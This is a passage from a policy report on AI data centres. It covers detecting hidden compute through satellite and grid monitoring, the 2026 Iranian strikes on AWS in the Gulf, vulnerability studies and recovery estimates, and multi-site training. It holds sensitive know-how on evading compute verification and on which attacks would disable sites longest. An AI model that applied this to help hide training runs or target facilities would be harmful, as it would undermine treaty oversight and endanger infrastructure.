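Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the visible signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller:

| Size | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside |
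|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container |

Satellites reportedly detect data centres above about 10 MW reliably, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. The evidence for this limit is thin because it comes from one test of an image-recognition program, which found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

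Ten megawatts is also enough for a serious training run. By SemiAnalysis's estimate for 8-bit training, 10,000 H100s would take about five and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of a recent frontier run, and 100,000 would take 17 days. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A country might therefore hide one frontier run, but it couldn't hide a large lead in total compute this way, because even 100,000 H100e is about 9% of Colossus 2.

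Electricity records could expose sites that satellites miss. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that a secret run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 20,000 H100s for two years, drawing 32 MW including cooling. That would be less than a fifth of the load at only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, which is few enough for inspectors to visit them all.

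The two-year run assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress for everyone. Parshall calculates that at today's pace, a run longer than about four and a half months would lose to one that started later with better hardware and methods. Finishing in that time would take around 107,000 H100s and 170 MW of power, which would be much harder to disguise.

Utilities already find loads far smaller than a data centre. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each drawing perhaps 20–40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%. A group of 16 H100s with cooling draws a similar amount to one of those sites, about 26 kilowatts, or as much as 20 American homes.

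An evader could put such groups behind the meters of larger businesses, where the extra load would be less obvious. If there are *k* secret sites among *N* possible hosts, and inspectors visit *n* hosts at random, then:

chance of missing every site ≈ (1 − *n* ÷ *N*)ᵏ

Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 of these groups, and that 235,000 American sites could host one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years, inspectors would need to make about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. The American workplace-safety agency carries out 30,000 inspections a year. If the groups could also hide inside much larger businesses, inspectors would need to make about 6,700 visits a year. Runs of 10²⁵ operations are harder to catch because they need only 13 groups, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year.

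These figures assume that an inspector always recognises the hardware, and that so many small groups can train one model together. They also assume that the authorities can trust the utilities' data, so the method would suit a government policing its own territory much better than one spying on a rival. It doesn't cover data centres with their own power plants.

A government could also build underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a submerged cluster of 100,000 H100e is technically possible, but that maintenance would be extremely difficult. At Parshall's rate of one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, the cluster would need about 17 repairs a day. A submerged site would be hard to find, so the best chance of detecting it would be during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure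 vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

Mines are a more practical hiding place, since technicians can walk in and the owner can pass off the digging as ordinary mining. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to look for underground construction. The cluster would also have to release its heat somewhere, and 100,000 H100s would give off about 160 MW at Parshall's figure of 1.6 kilowatts per chip with cooling. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, though the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research.

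### Evidence for treaties and for targeting

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to break an agreement: building a data centre that it forbids, and using a permitted one for forbidden training. Satellites can help detect the first because they can photograph a country without its permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyses satellite images to check on nuclear facilities.

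For the second, inspectors have to get inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining images with suppliers' records, visits to suspicious sites, and tamper-evident cameras around the chips. It also suggests checking a building's design, as nuclear inspectors do, to look for hidden rooms where the owner could keep undeclared chips.

An attacker doesn't need most of this information. The images that Epoch uses to measure a site also show its location and the cooling units and substations it needs to run. The US government can stop American satellite companies from releasing images of sensitive places, a power called shutter control. But Asia Times reports that MizarVision, a Chinese company, buys images from providers outside the United States, analyses them with AI and posts the results on social media. Restricting American companies therefore wouldn't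 hide New Carlisle, and American permits would still describe much of what is there.

Public information is therefore more useful for targeting than for verification. It also works much better for a red line based on cluster size than for one based on automated AI research, which a government could monitor only with spies or the rival's cooperation.

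## What attacks on data centres have done, and how well sites can be protected

Governments had almost no evidence about the effects of bombing a data centre until 2026, when Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Those attacks are good evidence of how long heavy physical damage can last, although the targets were ordinary cloud data centres in a war zone. The best-known study of American AI sites, by the consultancy Gladstone AI, is more relevant to national leads but much harder to check.

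### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged the site. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

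AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate "availability zones" within 100 kilometres of one another, so that if one zone fails, the others should take over. The March strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline. AWS at first blamed unidentified "objects" for sparks and a fire, and named drones only on the afternoon of 2 March, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting.

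*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that people across the region lost access to banking, payments and delivery apps. People elsewhere barely noticed the disruption, and Chan (2026), in the Associated Press report *Iran’s revenge*, contrasted it with earlier AWS software failures that had caused outages worldwide.

Amazon's estimates of the repair time kept growing. According to 404 Media, AWS first expected to restore connections within hours, then said recovery would take "at least a day". Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that by 3 March AWS was warning of a "prolonged" recovery. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that on 30 April AWS said recovery would take several months. Some customers' systems in the UAE were still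 working normally then, but AWS advised all customers there to move their systems elsewhere and stopped billing them.

AWS confirmed a new disruption in Bahrain on 24 March, after more drone attacks. An Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations there again at the start of April, according to a Financial Times source cited in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed only a fire at an unnamed company's site. A second availability zone failed that month, taking AWS's whole Bahrain region offline.

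On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the region's backup design could withstand. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most of the UAE region's customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach, according to *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News.

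Some of the strikes Iran has claimed on data centres are unconfirmed. On 2 April its Revolutionary Guards said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the city's government said this was false, according to Xinhua's *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny* (2026). On 21 July they said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for this. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was offline, but it had been offline for months, so the outage is not evidence of a strike. Some later news reports treat the July strike as fact.

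Other targets received only threats. In April, Iran threatened Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other American companies, and then Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW campus in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. By September, well over a year after the project was announced, OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may be one reason, but developers have also delayed many projects that faced no such threats.

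### What the strikes show about training

Cloud customers mostly run many small, separate jobs, which can move to any data centre with free servers and a copy of the data. A large training run is one job that needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips, so few other sites could take it over, but it can be resumed from a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Amazon's customers suffered most if they had no other copy of their data. An AI developer with a copy in another country would mainly have lost the use of its chips.

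The length of the outage is also a poor guide to repair times in Indiana or Texas. Fighting resumed in July, and Amazon had little reason to rush expensive equipment into buildings that Iran might hit again. In a country at peace, engineers could start work as soon as the fire was out. The Gulf outages do show that money doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. Amazon planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in infrastructure, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), yet six months after the strikes it still had no date for reopening either region. The company stayed financially healthy, with AWS taking in $42.2 billion in revenue in the second quarter, when Bahrain was completely offline.

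The attacks are even weaker evidence about whether China would strike an American cluster, because Iran was already at war with the United States. Kahn reports that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for intelligence. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Guards chose the Bahrain site because of such links to the military. No outside observer has established whether the strikes interrupted any military work.

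### What the Gladstone study found

The founders of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people for *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers and data-centre builders. In November 2024, they and a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel toured a data centre used by a big cloud company, and the team looked for ways to disable it.

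One member of the team thought an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead estimated that repairing the facility, worth about $2 billion, would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Many critical components were on back-order for several years, so other kinds of damage might take longer to fix. The Harrises wrote that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. If operators have since installed them, the $20,000 estimate is out of date.

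The Harrises concluded that all the leading American labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had access to them. People they spoke to described two past attacks, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. In one, intruders stole intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre. The other, which failed, targeted a component whose loss would have closed a similar site for months. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security "appear outdated".

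In interviews, some national security professionals said China might combine theft with sabotage. It would wait until an American lab was close to superintelligence, copy what it needed, and then quietly disrupt the lab while Chinese companies finished the work. This would damage an American lead far more than either step alone, because the American lab would slow down just as the Chinese companies caught up.

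The Harrises also worry about parts, because China makes many of the transformers, generators and other components that American data centres need. They say the great majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that saboteurs could use as a way in. Even without tampering with parts, China could delay deliveries to American sites, and buyers would blame high demand. Moving production to the United States or its allies would take years.

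Readers can check very little of this. Most interviewees are anonymous, and the Harrises removed the key details and even disguised the length of the missing passages. They had good reasons, since nobody should publish instructions for disabling a data centre. But the repair time comes from one person's estimate at one unnamed site, and readers can't tell how many of the 100 interviewees agreed with the stronger claims. Greg Allen of CSIS told Perrigo that Chinese intelligence services clearly outmatch the defences of American AI companies. His view supports the general warning but doesn't confirm any particular incident.

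Reports of tampered equipment need similar caution. In May 2025, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that inspectors had found undocumented communication devices in Chinese solar inverters and batteries. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and wanted more details and named sources. The evidence that the US depends on Chinese parts is much stronger than the evidence that China has sabotaged them, and this dependence alone is enough to lengthen repairs.

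### Who is responsible for protecting American sites

American data centres don't have the federal status that power stations and water systems have. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that the industry is not designated as critical infrastructure under the national security memorandum that triggers federal coordination. The advocacy group ARI (2026) also wants this designation, along with more research and a system for sharing threat information. It argues that no company can defend itself alone, because weaknesses in shared software and equipment affect many companies at once.

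Both papers come from policy groups making a case, and neither is an official warning about a particular plot. But they do point out that government agencies may know of a threat that a data-centre operator doesn't, and that the operator may see odd failures without knowing that another company has had the same ones. The Harrises go further and want intelligence agencies involved from the design stage, because commercial operators don't know what a hostile state can do.

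### How the kinds of attack compare

The Gulf strikes and the Gladstone study give some idea of recovery times after physical damage. For the other kinds of attack, there is no comparable case involving a large AI site, so most of the table is a judgement based on what the owner would have to repair or replace.

| Kind of attack | Likely length of disruption | How easy it is to identify the attacker | Risk of escalation |
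|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | Six months to a year, longer if parts are scarce | Easy for missiles, harder for covert sabotage | High |
| Cyberattack | Days to weeks if the equipment survives, months if it doesn't | Slow and often uncertain | Moderate |
| Insider | Days to months, depending on the person's access | Investigators may find the person but not the government behind them | Low to moderate |
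| Supply-chain interference | Months to years, mostly as delays | Very hard to tell from an ordinary shortage | Low |

The most violent attacks may not cause the longest disruptions. China could slow American construction at much less risk by delaying parts than by attacking a site. A missile strike is a visible act of war, but it is normal for a supplier to ship transformers to its own country first. The United States already openly withholds chips from China to slow its AI development. Delays would take effect gradually, though, and American buyers could look for other suppliers.

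A cyberattack that leaves a site running may do more harm than one that shuts it down. ARI warns about systems that appear to work well while malicious code spreads through them. If someone corrupts a training run on day 20 and the developer finds out on day 60, the copies saved in those 40 days are suspect, so the developer loses 40 days of work plus the time spent investigating. After an obvious crash on day 60, it would lose only the work since the last save.

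Insiders can make any of the other attacks easier. The Harrises worry that Beijing could pressure employees with family or financial ties to China. They say some of these employees are American citizens, so a rule excluding people by nationality would miss them. American labs would also lose many of their researchers under such a rule, since the Harrises say a large fraction are Chinese nationals.

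The Harrises accept that no site can be impenetrable. They propose the more modest goal of making it impossible to disable one without leaving evidence of who did it, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate. Their proposal therefore also relies on deterrence, but it aims to deter sabotage rather than use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

### What limits the damage

Saving copies of the model is the cheapest protection. A developer that sends a copy far away every day loses at most a day of training when the site fails. Amazon's zones in Bahrain were separate enough to withstand an ordinary fire or power cut but not a war, so a second copy within 100 kilometres isn't safe. Extra copies also give thieves more places to steal the model from, and a developer that has lost its chips would be far worse off if a rival had its model.

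Spare capacity is harder to arrange. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Chan that Amazon sets up its services so that losing one data centre is fairly unimportant. But AI developers rarely keep chips idle for emergencies, because they are already short of them. After an attack on one site, they could take chips from customers, experiments or smaller training runs, which would spread the disruption across the whole company. This is easier with present training runs, because a typical frontier run draws about 42 MW and could move from a gigawatt campus to a much smaller one.

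Stockpiling equipment that takes a long time to arrive would help most with repairs. Large transformers can take more than two years to arrive, so the Gladstone estimate of six months to a year holds only if the transformers survive or the owner can get replacements ahead of other buyers. The Harrises think the government could use special powers to shorten the wait. Companies could also share spares, since few attackers could hit all their sites at once, but the sites would need to use compatible parts.

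Some of this spending is easy to justify. If the owner writes off a $2 billion facility over five years, an attack that leaves it idle for six months to a year wastes $200–400 million. Preventing a 5% yearly chance of such an attack would be worth $10–20 million a year, before counting lost revenue or the effect on the AI race. The cheap additions in the Gladstone study should therefore be worth buying at almost any plausible level of risk, though protection against a determined military probably wouldn't be.

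Data-centre security is currently designed mainly to stop people on the ground. Chan lists guards, fences, cameras and alarms, none of which stops a drone. After the March strikes, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence. That would help, but Amazon's sites in Bahrain were repeatedly damaged even though the country hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. Air defences protect some places better than others, and a commander short of interceptors might reasonably protect a port or a desalination plant instead of a data centre. Much of the equipment a data centre depends on is outside the main building, so strengthening the building alone wouldn't be enough.

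Location makes a bigger difference. New Carlisle is thousands of kilometres from any hostile army, whereas the Gulf sites were within reach of cheap drones. Building in a remote part of a safe country would also limit civilian deaths, as Hendrycks and his co-authors want, but the prospect of fewer deaths may make an attack more tempting. A remote location does not protect against hackers or late deliveries. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres, which would be harder to hit but also harder to cool.

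Stricter security takes years to add. The Harrises use a security scale from a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft. An expert they interviewed thought it would take at least 18 months to two years to reach the fourth level, which is meant to stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers. The fifth and highest level would almost certainly need new buildings, with isolated networks and parts from highly trusted suppliers. Even that level is designed to stop theft, not to keep a site running after an attack, so a developer that met it could still lose a year because of a broken transformer.

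### How much time one lost site would cost

The delay to a single training run depends on where the developer can continue it. If a recent copy is safe and the developer moves to another site:

delay = time to set up elsewhere + remaining run × (1 ÷ relative speed − 1)

If an attack came halfway through a 100-day run and setting up elsewhere took 30 days, the model would be 30 days late at a site of equal speed, 80 days late at half the speed and 180 days late at a quarter of the speed. The longest of these delays is about the same as the shortest repair time in the Gladstone study, so the developer would gain little by moving to a site that slow. Without a safe copy of the model, the developer would also have to repeat the first 50 days of work.

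The effect on the developer's whole programme depends on how much of its compute the site held. Assume that the site produces nothing until the owner replaces it, that the developer's planned compute grows 2.5 times a year, and that its other sites open on schedule. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, the formula for a lead in months gives the following loss:

| Share of the developer's compute at the lost site | Immediately | After 6 months without a replacement | After 12 months without a replacement |
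|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 months | 0.8 months | 0.5 months |
| 50% | 3.1 months | 1.7 months | 1.0 month |
| 75% | 6.1 months | 2.8 months | 1.6 months |

The size of the site affects the length of the setback more than replacement time does, as long as construction continues elsewhere. That is the weakest assumption here, because repairs would compete with new sites for the same electrical transformers. Researchers with fewer chips would also run fewer experiments, so their algorithms would probably improve more slowly. A developer with half its compute at one site should plan for a setback of about three months, or longer if the attack also delays its other projects.

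The country would lose much less time. New Carlisle draws about 1.2 GW, including cooling. If the United States had 72% of the world's 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, the same as its share of the chips, the site would be about 6% of the American total. By the same formula, losing 6% would set the country back about eight days. A national lead also depends on the best of the American developers that are still operating. If the leader lost three months and the runner-up had been two weeks behind it, the country's lead would fall by two weeks.

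At these growth rates, an attacker would have to disable roughly 60–80% of America's AI compute to erase a lead of four to seven months. At the end of 2025, 60% was about 13 GW, equivalent to roughly eleven sites drawing 1.2 GW each. Almost all real sites were far smaller, so the attacker would have had to hit more than eleven. An attacker who couldn't reach enough sites would do better to target something many of them share, such as the supply of chips or transformers, but the shortage would take months to have an effect.

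## Whether training can be split across distant sites

A developer that could train one model at many sites wouldn't need a gigawatt in any one place, and an attacker couldn't end the run by hitting a single campus. Companies already train models across neighbouring buildings. Doing the same between cities is harder, mostly because the sites have to exchange so much data.

### Why training normally stays in one place

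At each training step, the chips process a batch of text and work out how to change every number in the model. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers divide it among many chips, which pass partial results to one another throughout the step. Developers also run several copies of the whole model at once, each on different text. At the end of the step, the copies average their changes so they all start the next step with the same numbers.

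This means one slow chip or cable holds up all the others. The method relies on a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and hardware that seldom fails, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. A cluster can have all of these even if it fills several buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster in which the links between buildings are no more congested than those between zones of the same building.

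Over longer distances, it makes sense to keep each copy of the model at one site, because the copies exchange data only once per step. The delay from distance itself is small. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, while a large training step can last several seconds. The volume of data is a much bigger obstacle:

bandwidth needed = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ time allowed

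A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make it up, takes up 16 terabits if each is stored as a 16-bit number. If the sites have a quarter of a second to exchange updates of that size, each link must carry 64 terabits a second, about a million times a typical home upload speed.

Slower links leave the chips idle. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives the example of a step that takes 4 seconds, followed by a 60-second exchange over the internet, so the chips would be working only 6% of the time. A developer can avoid this by building a much faster network or by having the sites exchange updates less often.

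### Synchronising at every step over fast fibre

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* set out a design for a 10 GW training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with roughly 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km loop of fibre would connect them. The sites would run about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. Running at 30% of peak speed for 100 days, the chips would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations, about 500 times as many as a recent frontier run.

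The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and learns from 1.1 billion tokens, or fragments of words, at each step. Larger batches would give the sites more time between exchanges, but Epoch estimates that the extra text would add little beyond that size. The run needs about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch wanted the exchange to add no more than 5% to this, which left about a quarter of a second:

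sending the updates: 72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

travelling the loop: 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km ≈ 0.02 seconds

Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

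That price looks too low. The budget lists fibre and switches but not the optical transceivers that put signals onto the fibre. With 120 fibre pairs carrying 64 channels each, the 23 links would need about 350,000 transceivers. If these cost $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion, which is still only 4% of construction costs. Getting permits to lay cable across many states could be harder than paying for it. Epoch also doubts that these particular power plants would offer so much capacity.

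A smaller test suggests that the method works over long distances. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips, split between two data centres 1,000 km apart, at more than 96% of its single-site speed. But those chips would draw only about 4 MW, so the test provides little evidence about running a petabit network.

### Letting sites work alone for many steps

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Every site starts a round with the same model and trains its own copy for *H* steps without contacting the others. The sites then combine their work:

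change at one site = weights at the start of the round − that site's weights after *H* steps

average change = sum of all the sites' changes ÷ number of sites

new shared weights = old shared weights − step size × average change

Suppose a shared weight starts at 10 and two sites move it to 8 and 9. The average change is a decrease of 1.5, so plain averaging with a step size of 1 gives a new shared weight of 8.5. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the current one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum gives much better models than averaging alone.

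A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in small pieces while training continues, so the links carry a steady flow of data instead of occasional bursts. For the trillion-parameter model, with five-second steps and the traffic spread evenly, the savings would be:

| How the sites synchronise | Data per exchange | Time allowed | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit numbers | 16 terabits | 0.25 seconds | 64,000 gigabits per second |
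| Every 500 steps, 16-bit numbers | 16 terabits | 2,500 seconds | 6.4 gigabits per second |
| Every 500 steps, 4-bit numbers | 4 terabits | 2,500 seconds | 1.6 gigabits per second |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions using links of 2–5 gigabits a second. Existing connections between data centres can often provide that much bandwidth.

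It's less clear how much worse the resulting models are. Copies that train separately diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI, using results from Charles and colleagues, calculates that going from one site to eight is like dividing compute by 1.5. By the formula for a lead in months, that is a loss of about a month and a half. Kryś and colleagues cite the same work for a more hopeful finding, that DiLoCo improves with model size and can beat ordinary training in some settings.

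Google's newer version supports the hopeful reading. Douillard and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips, and these scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. But their longest run, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly 3,000 times fewer than a frontier run. Outside Google, *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports that a small model reached a perplexity of 34.7 when trained across three supercomputers and 28.2 when trained in one place (lower is better). Communication took only 6% of the time, so the network doesn't explain the worse score.

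Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its scores, is easier to split. Most of the work is generating answers, and the chips doing this need only an occasional copy of the latest weights. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system with training in one data centre and answer generation in another. At first, each generating chip waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. The designers then had the system send one copy over the long link and spread it locally, so only the first pair of chips had to wait, for 2.5 seconds. Distance will matter less as developers move more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

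### The largest multi-site runs so far

| Model | Where training took place | What is known about its scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 1.5 | Several data centres, distances undisclosed | Frontier model of 2024 | Kryś and colleagues |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | Several data centres, distances undisclosed | Frontier model of early 2025 | Kryś and colleagues |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | Several nearby buildings | Estimated 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Epoch AI |
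| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B | Two sites 1,000 km apart | About 3,000 chips | Nvidia |
| Google's 12-billion-parameter test | Four American regions | Far below frontier scale | Douillard |

No company has published details of a frontier training run split over a long distance. The frontier models on the list were trained at sites that were close together or an undisclosed distance apart, and the known long-distance runs were much smaller.

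Microsoft is the company most likely to change this. According to GeekWire, it announced in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that the work had to be spread out because of the availability of land and power, and that the sites can act together on one training job. It does not name any model trained this way. By Epoch AI's count, the Wisconsin campus had no working AI chips when Microsoft made the announcement, and got its first some time between January and April 2026. By April it had about 450,000 H100e, and Epoch expected Atlanta to reach 740,000 in June. Together the two campuses would then have slightly more than Colossus 2.

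Google's sites are closer together. Three of its campuses around Council Bluffs and Omaha are about 15 miles apart, according to SemiAnalysis. Their combined capacity is roughly 380,000 H100e, based on Epoch's figures for mid-2026. A ranking of single sites therefore understates how much compute Google could use in one training run.

Epoch's October 2025 study predicted that developers would build multi-gigawatt sites before splitting runs over long distances, and would turn to splitting mainly for clusters above 10 GW. The predicted order looks about half right. Companies still want giant campuses, and Epoch AI lists five that should each pass 1.5 GW of IT power by 2028. But the largest site running in November 2026 had only just passed 1 GW, and Microsoft was building its long-distance network well before that. Smaller companies can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre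 AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 km apart into one cluster. Developers seem to be pursuing larger sites and faster links at the same time.

### China's 40-city network

China opened its Future Network Test Facility on 3 December 2025. It connects 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical fibre, and Chinese media say that data centres linked by it achieve 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a summary of press reports by the data-centre contractor Introl, repeats the claim without specifying the model, number of chips or test conditions.

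The project's director, Liu Yunjie, told the South China Morning Post that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes more than 500,000 steps, and that each step takes about 16 seconds on this network and over 20 seconds longer without it. That comes to about 93 days with the network and at least 208 without it. Because the comparison is with a worse network, it doesn't show how close the facility comes to the training speed of a single site.

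Liu's other example also overstates the network's advantage. His team sent 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in under 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days on the "regular internet". That is about 100 gigabits a second, which is fast, but the 699-day figure implies a connection of less than 10 megabits a second, slower than many homes have. Even at 100 gigabits a second, sending 16-bit updates for a model with 300 billion parameters would take 48 seconds, three times as long as Liu's training step. The training figure must therefore depend on faster links or a method that sends less data.

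The 98% figure is still believable for a small test, since Nvidia reported 96% over 1,000 km. Chinese engineers have also trained across sites using domestic hardware. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a trial with 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centres. But the Zhengzhou cluster has 100,000 chips, and nothing published so far shows a Chinese frontier model trained over the 40-city network.

If the network does work at scale, it would help China mainly by letting it pool the different kinds of chips it already has. Google's experiments suggest that mixing chips is possible within limits. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on two generations of Google's chips with no loss of quality, even though the slowest group ran 18% slower than the fastest. Combining Huawei and Nvidia chips would be harder because they differ in software as well as speed.

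### Training over the ordinary internet

Some companies want to train models on computers that volunteers and small data centres contribute over the internet. Kryś and colleagues call this decentralised training, and use "distributed" only for training that one organisation runs across its own sites. Only distributed training is a realistic way for a leading developer to get round a shortage of power.

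Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take 5,000 years if the computers synchronised at every step. The problem becomes manageable with DiLoCo, a method that lets computers synchronise less often, and compression, which shrinks the updates they exchange. Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers that worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates.

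By December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch doubts that they will, because the volunteers would have to find the chips. Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak, a fifth of the compute used in a recent frontier run. Quality also suffers as the number of participants grows. Extrapolating from the loss of quality seen with eight sites suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result.

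### What splitting does for the power supply

A developer can already send experiments, customer requests and separate training runs to different sites, and today's frontier runs fit easily on one campus. Splitting a single run across sites would matter for the 4–16 GW runs that Epoch and EPRI forecast for 2030.

Smaller sites can still face delays. According to Epoch's study, grid requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months, and the 23 sites in its design would average over 400 MW each. The design avoids this wait by using power plants that are idle most of the time, so the data centres would have to cut their power use when the grid needed those plants.

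DiLoCo suits that arrangement because sites can leave a run and rejoin it. Douillard and colleagues tested this by starting with four groups of chips and adding up to twelve more for part of the run, to mimic spare capacity becoming available at night. Training finished 38% sooner, compared with 20% for conventional training with the same additions. A site with a late power connection could also join halfway through, so the other sites wouldn't have to wait for it.

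Splitting training across sites therefore weakens the argument that local power shortages in America will give China a lead. It helps a country short of chips much less, because dividing a run among more sites doesn't reduce the number of chips the run needs.

### Whether smaller sites would be harder to find

Kryś and colleagues warn that splitting training across sites could make it harder to detect and regulate. A developer could also evade rules that apply above a compute threshold by dividing a run among several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole run. The companies might notice the traffic between the parts, but only if they shared information, and a developer using DiLoCo could disguise the traffic by varying when the parts exchange data.

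Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use compute to regulate AI, had already been more reassuring in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They pointed out that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even when all of each company's sites are counted together. Governments can follow those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Both the sites and the construction of fibre links between them would still be too big to hide.

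The argument about ownership is stronger than the one about fibre. Epoch's petabit loop would be conspicuous to build, but Google's training run across four regions needed only ordinary links. Transformer's article also acknowledges that reinforcement learning could remove the need for both large sites and new fibre.

The size of each site depends on the developer's goal. Each of Epoch's 23 sites would have more power than Huawei's whole Horinger campus, which researchers measured from satellite images. A typical frontier run needs only about 42 MW. Split among six sites, that is 7 MW at each, or just under 10 MW with cooling, which is about the smallest load that satellites can reportedly detect reliably. Splitting therefore makes a single secret run easier to hide, but matching Colossus 2 with sites this small would take more than a hundred of them.

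### Fewer vital sites, more vital links

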